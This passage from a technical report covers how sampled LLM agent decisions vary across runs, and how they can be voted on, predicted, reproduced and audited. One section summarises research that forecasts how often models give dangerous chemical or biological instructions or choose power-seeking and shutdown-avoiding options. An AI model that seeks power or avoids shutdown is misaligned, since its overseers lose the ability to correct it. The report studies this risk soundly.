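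On a set of hard mathematics problems, plain voting levelled off at about 36% accuracy and score-weighted voting at about 63%. Pairwise comparison of the five most common answers reached 85.6%. The researchers chose problems with low accuracy and many different answers, and the traces came from several models, so the gain might be smaller with traces from a single model. Comparing the 20 most common answers instead of five lowered accuracy to 63.1%, possibly because a Borda-like sum depends on which other answers are compared, though the judge may also have made more mistakes on rare answers.

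These experiments all used questions with answer keys, so they test whether rankings and comparisons help to find a correct answer. They can't show which rule is best for a decision that has no correct answer.

### Voting on reasons or on conclusions

Majority voting can apply to the reasons for a decision as well as to the decision itself. Suppose a refund is due only if the item is faulty and the claim was made in time, and a model samples three traces to assess a request.

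| Trace | Is the item faulty? | Is the claim in time? | Is a refund due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each trace applies the rule correctly, yet one majority finds that the item is faulty, another finds that the claim is in time, and a third rejects the refund. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts in 1986, and it became known as the doctrinal paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit later named the general version the discursive dilemma. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) explains the dilemma as a choice between having the group vote on the premises and infer the conclusion, and having members reach their own conclusions and vote on those.

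Sampling more traces doesn't necessarily remove the inconsistency. Suppose each trace has a 65% chance of finding the item faulty and, independently, a 65% chance of finding the claim in time. Only about 42% of traces then support a refund. As the number of traces grows, it becomes nearly certain that majorities will accept each premise but reject the refund. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) cites work by Christian List that gives conditions under which the probability of the paradox approaches 1 and conditions under which it approaches 0.

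If both premises are matters of fact, we can ask which method is more accurate. *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) compares the methods by defining a judge's competence as the probability of deciding each premise correctly. Suppose each trace is right about each premise 65% of the time, and its errors on the two are independent. The table gives the chance that three traces reach the right decision.

| True situation | Vote on the refund | Vote on each premise |
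|---|---|---|
| Faulty and in time | 38% | 52% |
| Only one condition met | 87% | 80% |
| Neither condition met | 96% | 92% |

With three traces, voting on the premises grants more of the refunds that are due than voting on the refund does, but also more that aren't. With a very large number of traces, voting on the premises is almost always right in all three situations, because a majority is almost always right about each premise. With that many traces, voting on the refund is almost always wrong when the item is faulty and the claim is in time. An operator can vote on the premises by having every trace record its findings separately and using ordinary software to apply the refund rule to the majority findings, but the operator must know the relevant conditions in advance.

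Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. When a group must judge two independent propositions and their conjunction, no rule can do all four of these things: accept every combination of consistent judgements, always reach a complete and consistent set of judgements, treat all voters alike, and treat all propositions alike, deciding each one only from the votes on it.

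The three traces above show why. Two of them accept that the item is faulty, two accept that the claim is in time, and two accept that no refund is due. A rule that treats traces alike and propositions alike must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting them is contradictory, and so is rejecting them, because then the item works, the claim is late and a refund is due.

An operator therefore has to give up at least one condition. Voting on the premises treats them differently from the conclusion. Following a single trace treats the traces unequally, but it yields a coherent set of reasons whenever that trace is coherent. The operator could also accept a statement only if more than two thirds of the traces support it. For two premises and their conjunction, this threshold prevents contradictions, but it can leave questions open. In the example, no statement has enough support,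 so the agent could refer the request to a human colleague.

If the operator votes on the decision alone, the result may have no coherent rationale. The reason for refusal in trace 2 is that the claim was late, and in trace 3 it is that the item wasn't faulty. Most of the traces contradict each reason. The company could send the customer the reasoning from either trace, but it would be giving a minority finding as the reason for a majority decision. That also matters to anyone who later audits the refusal.

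A commenter on the forum post *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus* argues that nothing has gone wrong in such cases, because different people make up each majority, so no single majority contradicts itself, and two of three judges do believe the claim fails. This is a fair defence of the refusal if only the outcome matters, but it doesn't help a company that owes the customer a reason. The post's author replies that some bodies must decide the premises separately, and Pettit's examples include committees that have to judge a case on its merits.

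Traces can agree unanimously on a decision but disagree about the reasons. Suppose a refund also requires a receipt, and each of three traces finds that a different condition fails. All three refuse the refund, although each condition is met according to two of the three. An operator who looked only at the decisions would see perfect agreement. The encyclopedia calls a unanimous preference spurious when it rests on mutually inconsistent beliefs, as when two men both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning.

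## How well do repeated runs predict an agent's next decision?

Repeated runs can show how often an agent makes each decision, but not which decision it will make next. Before a run starts, nobody can predict the refund agent's decision with better than 40% accuracy, but it will almost certainly approve between 350 and 450 of the next 1,000 identical requests. Prediction is harder for rare actions, long tasks and situations that differ from the tests.

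### One decision and many decisions

The chance of predicting a single run correctly is the probability that the agent makes the predicted decision. The best strategy is therefore to predict approval, the most likely decision, every time, which gives an accuracy of 40%. Varying the predictions to match the agent's frequencies lowers the accuracy to 34.5%. More test runs help to identify the most likely decision, but they can't raise the accuracy above 40%.

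This limit on prediction applies only before the run begins. Once the agent has started to argue from policy in its trace, anyone reading the trace can predict a refusal with near certainty. An operator who monitors traces can therefore stop some decisions that nobody could have predicted before the run.

How often an agent makes a given decision over many runs is easier to predict than its next decision, because chance differences between runs largely cancel out. If the refund agent approves with probability p, the share of approvals in N runs has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N), which is about 1.5 percentage points for 1,000 runs.

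In *SWE-agent* (2024), a software-repair agent using GPT-4 attempted the same set of tasks six times. It solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of them in each run, but 32.7% at least once across the six runs. One run was therefore enough to predict the next run's success rate closely, but not which tasks the agent would solve.

### How many runs give a useful estimate?

If an agent approves k of n test requests, the natural estimate of its approval probability is p̂ = k/n. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true probability:

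[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Test runs | Approvals | 95% interval for the approval probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 17% to 69% |
| 100 | 40 | 31% to 50% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 37% to 43% |

The Wilson interval still gives a sensible range when an action never occurs. With no occurrences in 20 runs, it extends from 0 to 16%, while the simpler formula p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) gives a range of zero width.

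A prediction about future runs needs a wider range than an estimate of the agent's underlying approval rate, because chance affects the future runs too. After 40 approvals in 100 tests, the 95% range for the next 100 runs is about 26 to 54 approvals. For the next 10,000 runs, almost all the uncertainty comes from having only 100 tests, so the range is roughly 31% to 50%, about the same as for the underlying rate.

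Small samples also make agents look more consistent than they are if the researcher compares the runs with the most common outcome among those same runs. Azevedo, Lima and Faria (2026), in *ARIA*, ran each of six scenarios five times with an agent that tests car infotainment systems. In 25 of the 30 runs, or 83%, the outcome matched the most common one for that scenario. But an agent that chose between two outcomes by coin flip would score 69% on average, because one outcome always occurs in at least three of five runs.

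All these calculations assume that the runs are independent. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* notes that this assumption fails if an earlier run changes a database that later runs use. For example, if the first test run marks an order as refunded, the second run starts from a different situation.

### Actions that never appear in testing

If an action has probability p, the chance that it never appears in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper 95% bound of

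1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 300 runs without a single occurrence, the bound is about 1%. That would still allow 100 occurrences in 10,000 uses.

Suppose the refund agent has a 0.1% chance of sending a customer's details to the wrong address. A test of 100 runs will miss this error 90% of the time, but the agent will make it about ten times in 10,000 uses. An operator would need about 3,000 runs without the error to lower the bound to 0.1%, and about 3 million to lower it to one in a million.

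Real requests also differ in risk. If request i has probability p_i of producing the action, the chance of at least one occurrence across n requests is

1 − Π_i (1 − p_i).

If an agent has a 0.1% chance of taking an action on each request, it has a 63% chance of taking that action at least once in a thousand requests.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Much of the risk often comes from a few unusually dangerous prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate how dangerous the worst prompt will be in a much larger set than the one they tested:

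1. Estimate the probability p that each test prompt produces the behaviour.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score there back to a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

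The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three forms, and the line is approximately straight for one of them, the Gumbel form.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. From the first point to the second, −log p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If the trend is a straight line, −log p falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast is therefore 0.56% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 2.1% for the worst of 100,000.

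Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using prompts that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their forecasts of the worst prompt's risk, 72% were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

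A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety decision, since with a forecast of 1% the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The researchers used the method to forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Its average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But it lost much of this advantage where it is most needed, on questions where no test prompt had made the bad option the likelier choice. The errors there were 14 and 18 points.

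The forecasts assume that later prompts resemble the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt to the model. The forecasts depend on only ten of the test prompts, so choosing a different test set can change them considerably. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for sets up to about a thousand times larger than the test set, but companies may handle billions of requests.

In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one fixed output directly from the model. With reasoning models, the probability of a decision after a reasoning trace has to be estimated from repeated runs. If that probability is 0.01%, there is a 95% chance that the decision will never appear in 500 runs. Jones and colleagues suggest saving effort by stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to be among the riskiest.

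### How differences build up over many steps

An agent may make dozens of decisions in one task. If a second run repeats each of the first run's decisions with probability r, it repeats all n of them with probability rⁿ. With r = 0.98, two runs make all the same decisions 36% of the time in a 50-decision task and 13% of the time in a 100-decision task.

Two runs can take different paths to the same result, for example when different searches find the same document. Suppose two runs start in the same state. At each step, they separate with probability 0.02 if they are in the same state, and return to the same state with probability 0.20 if they are not. After 50 steps, they are in the same state 91% of the time, but they have matched at every step only 36% of the time. The product rⁿ is the probability that the whole path repeats, which can be much lower than the probability that the result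 repeats.

In some tasks, an agent can't recover from an error. *CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied workflows in which an agent must pass on items such as temporary web links unaltered and before they expire. A run's score is the product of its step scores, each 1 if correct and 0 if not, so one error fails the whole run. Many other benchmarks count any path to the right final state as a success. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate of the 38 models tested, at 77.8%.

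Considering possible future steps as well as the latest actions helps predict whether two runs will diverge. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) trained a measure that estimates at each turn how far future runs from the current state will diverge. They tested eight combinations of benchmark and model, with models from the Qwen 2.5 and 3.5 families. Using this measure reduced variation between runs in seven combinations, and agents made more progress on their tasks in all eight.

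### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two measures to describe repeated attempts at a task. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k tries, and pass^k is the probability that all k tries succeed. For a task with success probability p, they are

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If an agent has made m attempts and succeeded c times, the standard estimates use every possible group of k attempts:

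pass@k ≈ 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k) and pass^k ≈ C(c, k)/C(m, k).

If an agent succeeds in eight of ten attempts, for example, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three attempts contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 47%. Every group contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 100%.

Two agents with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in how often they solve a task at least once in k tries and how often they solve it in all k. If one agent always solves half its tasks and never solves the rest, both rates are 50% for any k. If another has a 50% chance on every task, it succeeds at least once in five tries 97% of the time and in all five only 3% of the time.

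Real agents fall between these extremes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on 500 software-repair tasks, including these results for two agents:

| Model | One try | At least once in five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving each task on each try, it would solve 88% of tasks at least once in five tries and about 0.5% of them all five times. The real figures are much closer together because some tasks are far easier for it than others.

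Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens but still reached the same result. Based on the same figures, five tries at a task would all succeed or all fail 63% of the time for DeepSWE-preview and 73% for Devstral-2. DeepSWE-preview ran at temperature 1.0 and Devstral-2 at 0.2, and they used different supporting software, so the models may not explain the whole difference.

There are fewer repeated tests of the latest models. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) ran agents twice on each of 18 tasks, in which they reconstruct a circuit from experiments on its pins. Claude Opus 5.5 passed both runs on six tasks and GPT-6 Astra on five, or seven with guidance about the circuit's function. With so few tasks, the 95% interval for Claude's rate of passing both runs is 16% to 56%, so these results can't show which model is more reliable.

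### How much agents' actions vary

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared the actions agents took across repeated runs of the same task, which success rates don't show. The agents called software tools to search contacts, send emails or schedule meetings. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, attempted 19 tasks ten times each. The tools were simulated and always returned the same output for the same input, so they added no variation.

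Yagubyan compared the sequences of tools used in two runs by counting the changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. The average similarity was 0.87, where 1 means identical. Agreement on the arguments (the details given to each tool) was only 0.69, with 0.52 for vague requests and 0.72 for clear ones. The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

When two runs differed, they first did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. Yagubyan suggests monitoring those steps, but easy tasks averaged about two tool calls and hard ones three, so there were few later steps where runs could first differ. In a question-answering test, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* found that Llama 3.1 70B's runs had diverged by the second step on about half the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

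That test covered four models and 200 questions, with ten runs per question. The models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct action sequences per ten runs, though Yagubyan gives the range as 2.0 to 4.2.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released up to mid-2026 on customer-service and general-assistant tasks. The models chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Yagubyan's agents mostly kept the same order, perhaps because their tasks were so short. Rabanser and colleagues also scored the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task. The score is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 for one that succeeds 90% of the time, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. Scores were low across the models and only slightly better in newer ones.

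### Does inconsistency predict failure?

In Yagubyan's data, agents completed tasks correctly 90.2% of the time when their tool sequences were highly consistent and 61.2% of the time when they weren't. Differences in tool arguments had no detectable relationship with failure. Many were harmless, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capital letters.

Differences between runs matter more when an agent is specifying a dose. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open-weight models on clinical tasks, running each task five times with identical inputs. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama 3.1 8B placed at least one order on 43 of 50 tasks. On 28 of those 43, the runs differed in a coded value, a dose or the substance to be tested. On 26 of the 43, the model placed an order in some runs and none in others.

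The benchmark's scores missed much of this. On 22 of the 43 tasks, all five runs failed, although the orders were materially different.

The link between inconsistency and failure could also arise because hard tasks cause both. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, accuracy was 82% to 87% on questions where repeated runs produced at most two different action sequences, and 41% to 65% where they produced at least four. After adjusting for difficulty, the link remained fairly strong for Gemini 3 Pro and weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and it disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

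Disagreement between runs can still help an operator decide when to ask a human. Llama, Claude and GPT-5 were right 87% to 88% of the time when three runs agreed, compared with 74% to 82% for a single run. Three runs agreed on 54% to 62% of questions, so people would handle the rest. For Gemini, accuracy was only about 1 point higher when the runs agreed. Each model also gave consistent answers that were usually marked wrong on 5.5% to 10% of the questions, though the scoring method rejected some correct answers.

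The number of runs affects some measures of inconsistency. If an agent departs from its usual action 10% of the time, at least one difference appears in 41% of five-run tests and 65% of ten-run tests. The chance that two randomly chosen runs differ is 18% in both cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also report the share of pairs of runs that differ, which researchers can compare across studies with different numbers of runs.

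### When deployment differs from the test

A confidence interval covers only the chance variation between runs in the situation tested. It doesn't allow for a customer who words the request differently or a company that changes its refund policy. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording instructions without changing their meaning lowered many models' success rates. They also note that companies change databases and tools after deployment, while most tests use a fixed environment.

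An operator who wants to know the average approval rate should test many different requests. Suppose approval probabilities vary between requests with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points around an average of 40%. Running one randomly chosen request 1,000 times estimates that average with a typical error of 20 points. Running 100 requests ten times each reduces the error to about 2.4 points, and running 1,000 requests once each reduces it to 1.5 points. The last design estimates the average most accurately but doesn't show how much the agent varies on any one request.

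Tests in a simulated environment can also fail to show what an agent would do next. In the clinical tests, the software reported the agent's orders as successful without sending them to the patient-record server. When Bellibatlu and colleagues tried the orders on the real server, it rejected those sent to one of the addresses the agents had used. In a hospital, the agent would have received an error message, and more runs of the same test would not show whether it would then have tried again, given up or placed a different order.

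Some results carry over between settings. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, the four models ranked in the same order for consistency on software repair as on question answering. But for both the most and the least consistent model, the number of steps relative to its average varied two to three times as much on software repair. A test in one setting may therefore help to choose between models without showing how much the chosen model will vary in another.

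After deployment, an operator can compare the agent's decisions with the test results. If the agent approved 400 of 1,000 varied test requests but approves 480 of the first 1,000 real ones, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The customers, their wording or the model may have changed, and rerunning the original test requests would help show whether the model has.

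## Can a sampled decision be reproduced?

Someone who runs a model on their own hardware can make it generate the same text twice, but only if they control the serving software as well as the sampling settings. Customers of a hosted model generally can't do this. For many purposes, reproducing the decision or the decision distribution is enough.

### Same text, same decision or same distribution

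| Target | What has to match | Typical purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Same text | Every token of the trace and the answer | Replaying a failure to find its cause |
| Same decision | The action, whatever the reasoning | Treating identical requests alike |
| Same decision distribution | The probability of each possible decision | Repeating a study, or predicting how often an agent approves refunds |

If two runs produce the same text, they also produce the same decision. Sampling from the same distribution doesn't guarantee this. For example, two runs of the refund agent on the same request match only about 35% of the time. Runs can also reach the same decision from different distributions, as when the agent could approve a request both before and after an update that halved its approval rate.

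To compare decisions, an operator must define which differences count. In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) call two results process-equivalent if they agree on every property that later steps use. If π picks out those properties, results y and y′ are equivalent when π(y) = π(y′). For a refund, the properties might be the amount and the account, but not the wording of the letter to the customer.

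### Why temperature zero isn't enough

A temperature of zero removes the random draw, but identical requests can still produce different texts. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs at temperature zero, and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new text.

Much of the remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because rounding removes each 0.4 in turn, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A model computes its logits from a huge number of such sums.

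Explanations differ for why the order would change between identical requests. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) gives the common explanation that graphics processors (GPUs) do many calculations in parallel and add up the results in an order that depends on scheduling. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, disputed this in September 2025. In passages that Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, the company argues that running a model usually involves no additions whose order depends on timing. It attributes most of the variation to changes in batch size.

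A batch is a group of requests that a server processes together. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the software splits up each sum, and so the order of the additions. A customer's output can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at the time.

Thinking Machines made the calculations batch-invariant by rewriting them so that each sum follows the same order at every batch size. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, as summarized by Zhu (2025), 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different texts before the change and one after it. The serving program SGLang now has a deterministic mode that builds on this work. Batch-invariant calculations are slower because the software can no longer choose the fastest way to split a sum for each batch size.

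Rounding can have larger effects in models that contain many sub-networks, or experts. A router sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can send the token to a different one, which does a different calculation. *Randomness in large language models* (Coqueret, Llull and colleagues, 2026) lists expert routing, rounding and silent model updates as sources of variation that remain at temperature zero.

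### From a near-tie to a different decision

At the first fork in the refund agent's traces, "customer" has a probability of 0.40 and "policy" 0.35 at temperature 1, so the logit for "customer" is about 0.13 higher. At temperature zero, the agent writes "customer" and approves the refund, unless rounding error shifts the gap by more than 0.13 toward "policy", in which case it writes "policy" and declines. The numerical error is still tiny, but every later token then follows a different text.

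In *Same Request, Different Answer*, Patodiya (2026) measured how often this kind of switch happens. Qwen2.5-7B, with its weights compressed to about four bits each, processed the same text in two ways that round numbers differently. The table shows how often the model's choice of token changed.

| Gap between the top two tokens, in logits | Positions where the token changed |
|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | 5 of 9 |
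| 0.03 to 0.1 | 14 of 33 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 22 of 90 |
| 0.3 to 1 | 20 of 246 |
| 1 to 3 | 4 of 629 |
| Above 3 | 0 of 8,038 |

About 0.6% of tokens had a gap below 0.1. At that rate, a reasoning trace of 5,000 tokens would contain about 30 such tokens. If each had an independent 10% chance of changing, at least one would change in about 96% of traces.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that a model's responses can change significantly with the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version. The effect was especially pronounced in reasoning models, which write long traces. Small rounding differences in early tokens led to different chains of thought and sometimes affected accuracy.

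A decision is often much easier to reproduce than the text that leads to it, because different texts often lead to the same answer. When Patodiya's compressed model answered 500 school mathematics problems both ways, the text differed on 45.4% of them, but only 12 answers (2.4%) changed between right and wrong.

A fixed seed doesn't solve the problem either, because it fixes the random numbers that the sampling software uses but not the probabilities. Suppose the software writes "customer" if the random number is below 0.400 and "policy" if it is between 0.400 and 0.750. A seed that gives 0.401 produces "policy". If rounding raises the logit for "customer" by 0.01, the boundary moves to 0.402, and the same seed produces "customer". At temperature zero there is no random draw, so a seed has no effect (zansara, a developer's blog).

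### Stored prompts and compressed weights

An agent usually resends the whole conversation at every step. To save time, many servers store their calculations for the text they have already processed, which is called prefix caching. The stored values can differ slightly from freshly computed ones because the server may have processed the text in pieces of a different size.

Patodiya tested the effect on 80 tasks in which an agent uses software tools over several turns. The temperature was zero, the seed was fixed, and the server handled one request at a time. With prefix caching off, a second run reproduced the first exactly in all ten combinations of model, weight format and serving program. This supports Thinking Machines' argument, since the GPU's parallel calculations caused no variation by themselves.

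Qwen2.5-7B's run with prefix caching differed from its run without caching on 36.2% of tasks when the model used 16-bit weights, and on 75.0% when it used roughly 4-bit weights. In a larger experiment that presented the tasks in ten random orders, the averages were 37.4% and 82.5%.

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. It hardly changed the number of near-ties, but it increased the typical effect of caching on the gap between the top two tokens from 0.028 to 0.16 logits. Patodiya then converted the quantised weights back to a 16-bit format, which kept their rounded values but used ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, and divergence fell to 33.4%. Most of the extra divergence therefore came from the serving program's arithmetic for quantised weights rather than from the weights' lost precision.

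All of these percentages compare a cached run with an uncached one. Two cached runs can also differ, depending on what the server has stored. llama.cpp, one of the two serving programs in the study, keeps whole conversations in memory and looks for similar ones to reuse. A second cached run differed from the first on 31 of 80 tasks with that feature at its default setting, but on only one with it off. When Patodiya restored the stored state before each request, cached runs reproduced exactly.

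In *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, Messina and Scotta (2026) call the variation that remains at a temperature setting of zero a "background temperature". The term reasonably describes what a customer sees, but Patodiya's results show that the variation need not involve chance, because a fully deterministic server can give different answers to the same request after different histories.

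Controlling the history can take little extra time. Switching off llama.cpp's store of conversations raised the average time per request from 0.290 to 0.305 seconds, while recomputing every prompt took 0.871 seconds. Caching had no detectable effect on average accuracy, so a company has little reason to turn it off unless it needs exact repeats. The models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters and ran on a single consumer graphics card, so the percentages may be quite different for large hosted models.

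### What customers of hosted models can control

A customer of a hosted model can't restore the server's state or choose which other requests are batched with theirs. Coqueret and colleagues conclude that exact reproduction is generally impossible through proprietary services. Running an open-weight model locally gives researchers more control, but the result still depends on their hardware and software.

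The basic settings for reproducing a decision may be unavailable. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in early 2026, OpenAI's service did not accept a temperature below 1 for GPT-5 mini, and that Anthropic, Google and xAI had no equivalent of OpenAI's seed setting. The paper also warns that a provider can update a model without changing its name.

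Model names can also be too vague to identify a version. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) lists the model name that each of six services returned with its answers. One was "mistral-large-latest", which could refer to a different model after the next release.

### Fixing the order of steps

An operator can also restrict what an agent does between the request and the decision. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) tested a harness, which is software that controls an agent's actions. The agents had to calculate expected losses on 12 loans or classify 10 clauses of a contract. The harness took them through four steps in a fixed order, allowed one tool per step and checked each result. A later version also required the agent to submit its plan in a standard format before starting.

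Each figure in the table is the share of 100 runs whose complete record matched the most common record.

| Task and model | No harness | First harness | With standard plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contract, Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loans, Gemma 3 27B | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract, Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 38% | 100% |

The first harness made both contract tests less reproducible. Dhage traced this to the written plans, where the same step might appear as "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in another. The tools and final outputs were already nearly identical from run to run.

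The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the later version logged the standardised plan instead of the model's own words, which removed differences in wording from the comparison. The agents completed 97% to 100% of runs correctly without the standardised plan and 98% to 100% with it. Most of the gain was therefore in reproducing the record, since the results were already stable.

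The later version used about 15% to 17% fewer tokens than running without a harness. Qwen ran 14% to 25% faster, but Gemma ran 41% to 47% slower, perhaps because it needed more attempts to write a valid plan. Both tasks had one correct procedure and one correct answer. On a refund request, a harness could make the agent check the purchase date before deciding, but the decision could still vary if the last step required the agent to weigh the customer's loyalty against the refund policy.

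Mandl and colleagues suggest letting the runs vary but checking each result against fixed conditions before it takes effect. Such a check could block a refund larger than the purchase price. Decisions could still be inconsistent, because approving and refusing the same request might both pass. Where consistency matters, they suggest replacing some of the model's judgements with fixed rules, comparing several runs or adding human review.

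### What votes and seeds can reproduce

A majority vote can make the decision more repeatable, though it doesn't reproduce any text. How much it helps depends on the gap between the top two answers. The table shows how often two separate attempts at the same refund request end in the same decision.

| Method | Approve 40%, decline 35%, refer 25% | Night shift: decline 60%, approve 40% |
|---|---|---|
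| One run | 35% | 52% |
| Vote over 101 traces | 59% | 96% |
| Vote over 800 traces | 90% | over 99% |

A vote can also magnify the effect of a silent update, as it does the effect of a customer's wording. If an update swapped the refund agent's two highest probabilities, approvals would fall by five percentage points with single runs, but from about 95% to about 5% with votes over 800 traces.

Recording the seed doesn't show how often the agent would decide differently. On a server that reproduces text exactly, 1,000 runs with one seed give 1,000 copies of a single draw. If that draw is a refusal, the agent will appear to refuse every time, although a new seed would lead to a different decision 65% of the time. Greedy decoding has the same limitation because it follows only one path.

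An operator who needs both exact repeats and the distribution of decisions can run the agent with 1,000 different seeds and record every seed. Each run is then repeatable, and the whole set shows how often the agent makes each decision.

### What researchers should report

Lars Vilhuber, one of Coqueret's co-authors, is the data editor for the American Economic Association's journals. He said in a talk, *Reproducibility in an AI World*, that he had experience with more than 1,700 reproducibility packages, almost none of which involved language models. Coqueret and colleagues have since proposed a reporting standard that treats each output as a draw from a distribution rather than a fixed measurement.

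*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) and *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) give overlapping advice, and Patodiya adds the details of the server. Together, they would have researchers report:

- the exact model version and the date of use
- the full prompt, the temperature and the other sampling settings
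- the number of runs and how much the results varied
- the raw outputs
- the serving program and its version, the weight format and the cache settings, if the researchers can find them out

Where a provider doesn't disclose a setting, researchers can follow *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* and record it as unknown.

A single run can be unrepresentative. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, had six models carry out a data analysis ten times under each combination of prompt and temperature, for 480 attempts in total. The results varied considerably even when the set-up was identical. A researcher could therefore run the analysis ten times and publish only the most convenient result.

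With the raw outputs, other researchers can repeat the analysis exactly without using the model. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) distinguishes this from resending the study's 320 requests to GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, which would produce "a new sample, not a replication".

A new sample can still confirm a finding. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness* counts a replication as successful if its estimates fall within margins researchers set in advance, such as two standard deviations from the original mean. This standard can be too easy to meet when the original study is small. If researchers measured the refund agent's 40% approval rate with batches of ten runs, two standard deviations would cover 9% to 71%.

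*How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* compares language models with research assistants, whose readings of historical documents economists have long accepted as data. It argues that requiring exact reproducibility would mean giving up the best available models and many large projects.

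## How can a decision that might have gone otherwise be audited?

An audit can examine one past decision, the policy behind it, or the vote that produced it. Each needs different records, and a company that keeps only the final answer and one reasoning trace can't supply most of them.

| Subject of the audit | Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| One past decision | Did this run use the right facts and follow the rules? | The full input, the trace, the results of any tools, the model version and the sampling settings |
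| The policy | How often does the agent make each decision, and what changes that? | Access to the same model, and repeated runs on the same request and on slightly altered ones |
| A vote | Did the count include every run, under rules fixed in advance? | Every answer, including discarded ones, and the rules for merging answers, breaking ties and stopping |

Suppose a customer complains that the refund agent declined a request. If the trace contains the wrong purchase date, the auditor has found an error, regardless of how other runs would have turned out. If the facts in the trace are right, the trace doesn't show whether the agent declines nearly all such requests or would have decided differently in 65% of runs, but the auditor can find out by running the agent repeatedly.

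An auditor can alter the request to see what the decision depends on. If the company accepts returns for 30 days, changing the purchase date from 29 to 31 days ago should make refusal more likely, but changing the customer's surname should make no difference.

Discarding traces can change the result of a vote. Suppose an operator discards any trace that runs out of space before reaching a decision, and a quarter of the customer-first traces are too long. Of every 100 traces, 30 then approve, 35 decline and 25 refer, so decline wins. A log of only the 90 remaining votes would look complete. Even a log of all 100 traces may not contain one coherent reason for the result, because traces that reach the same answer can contradict each other.

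### Why one trace explains little

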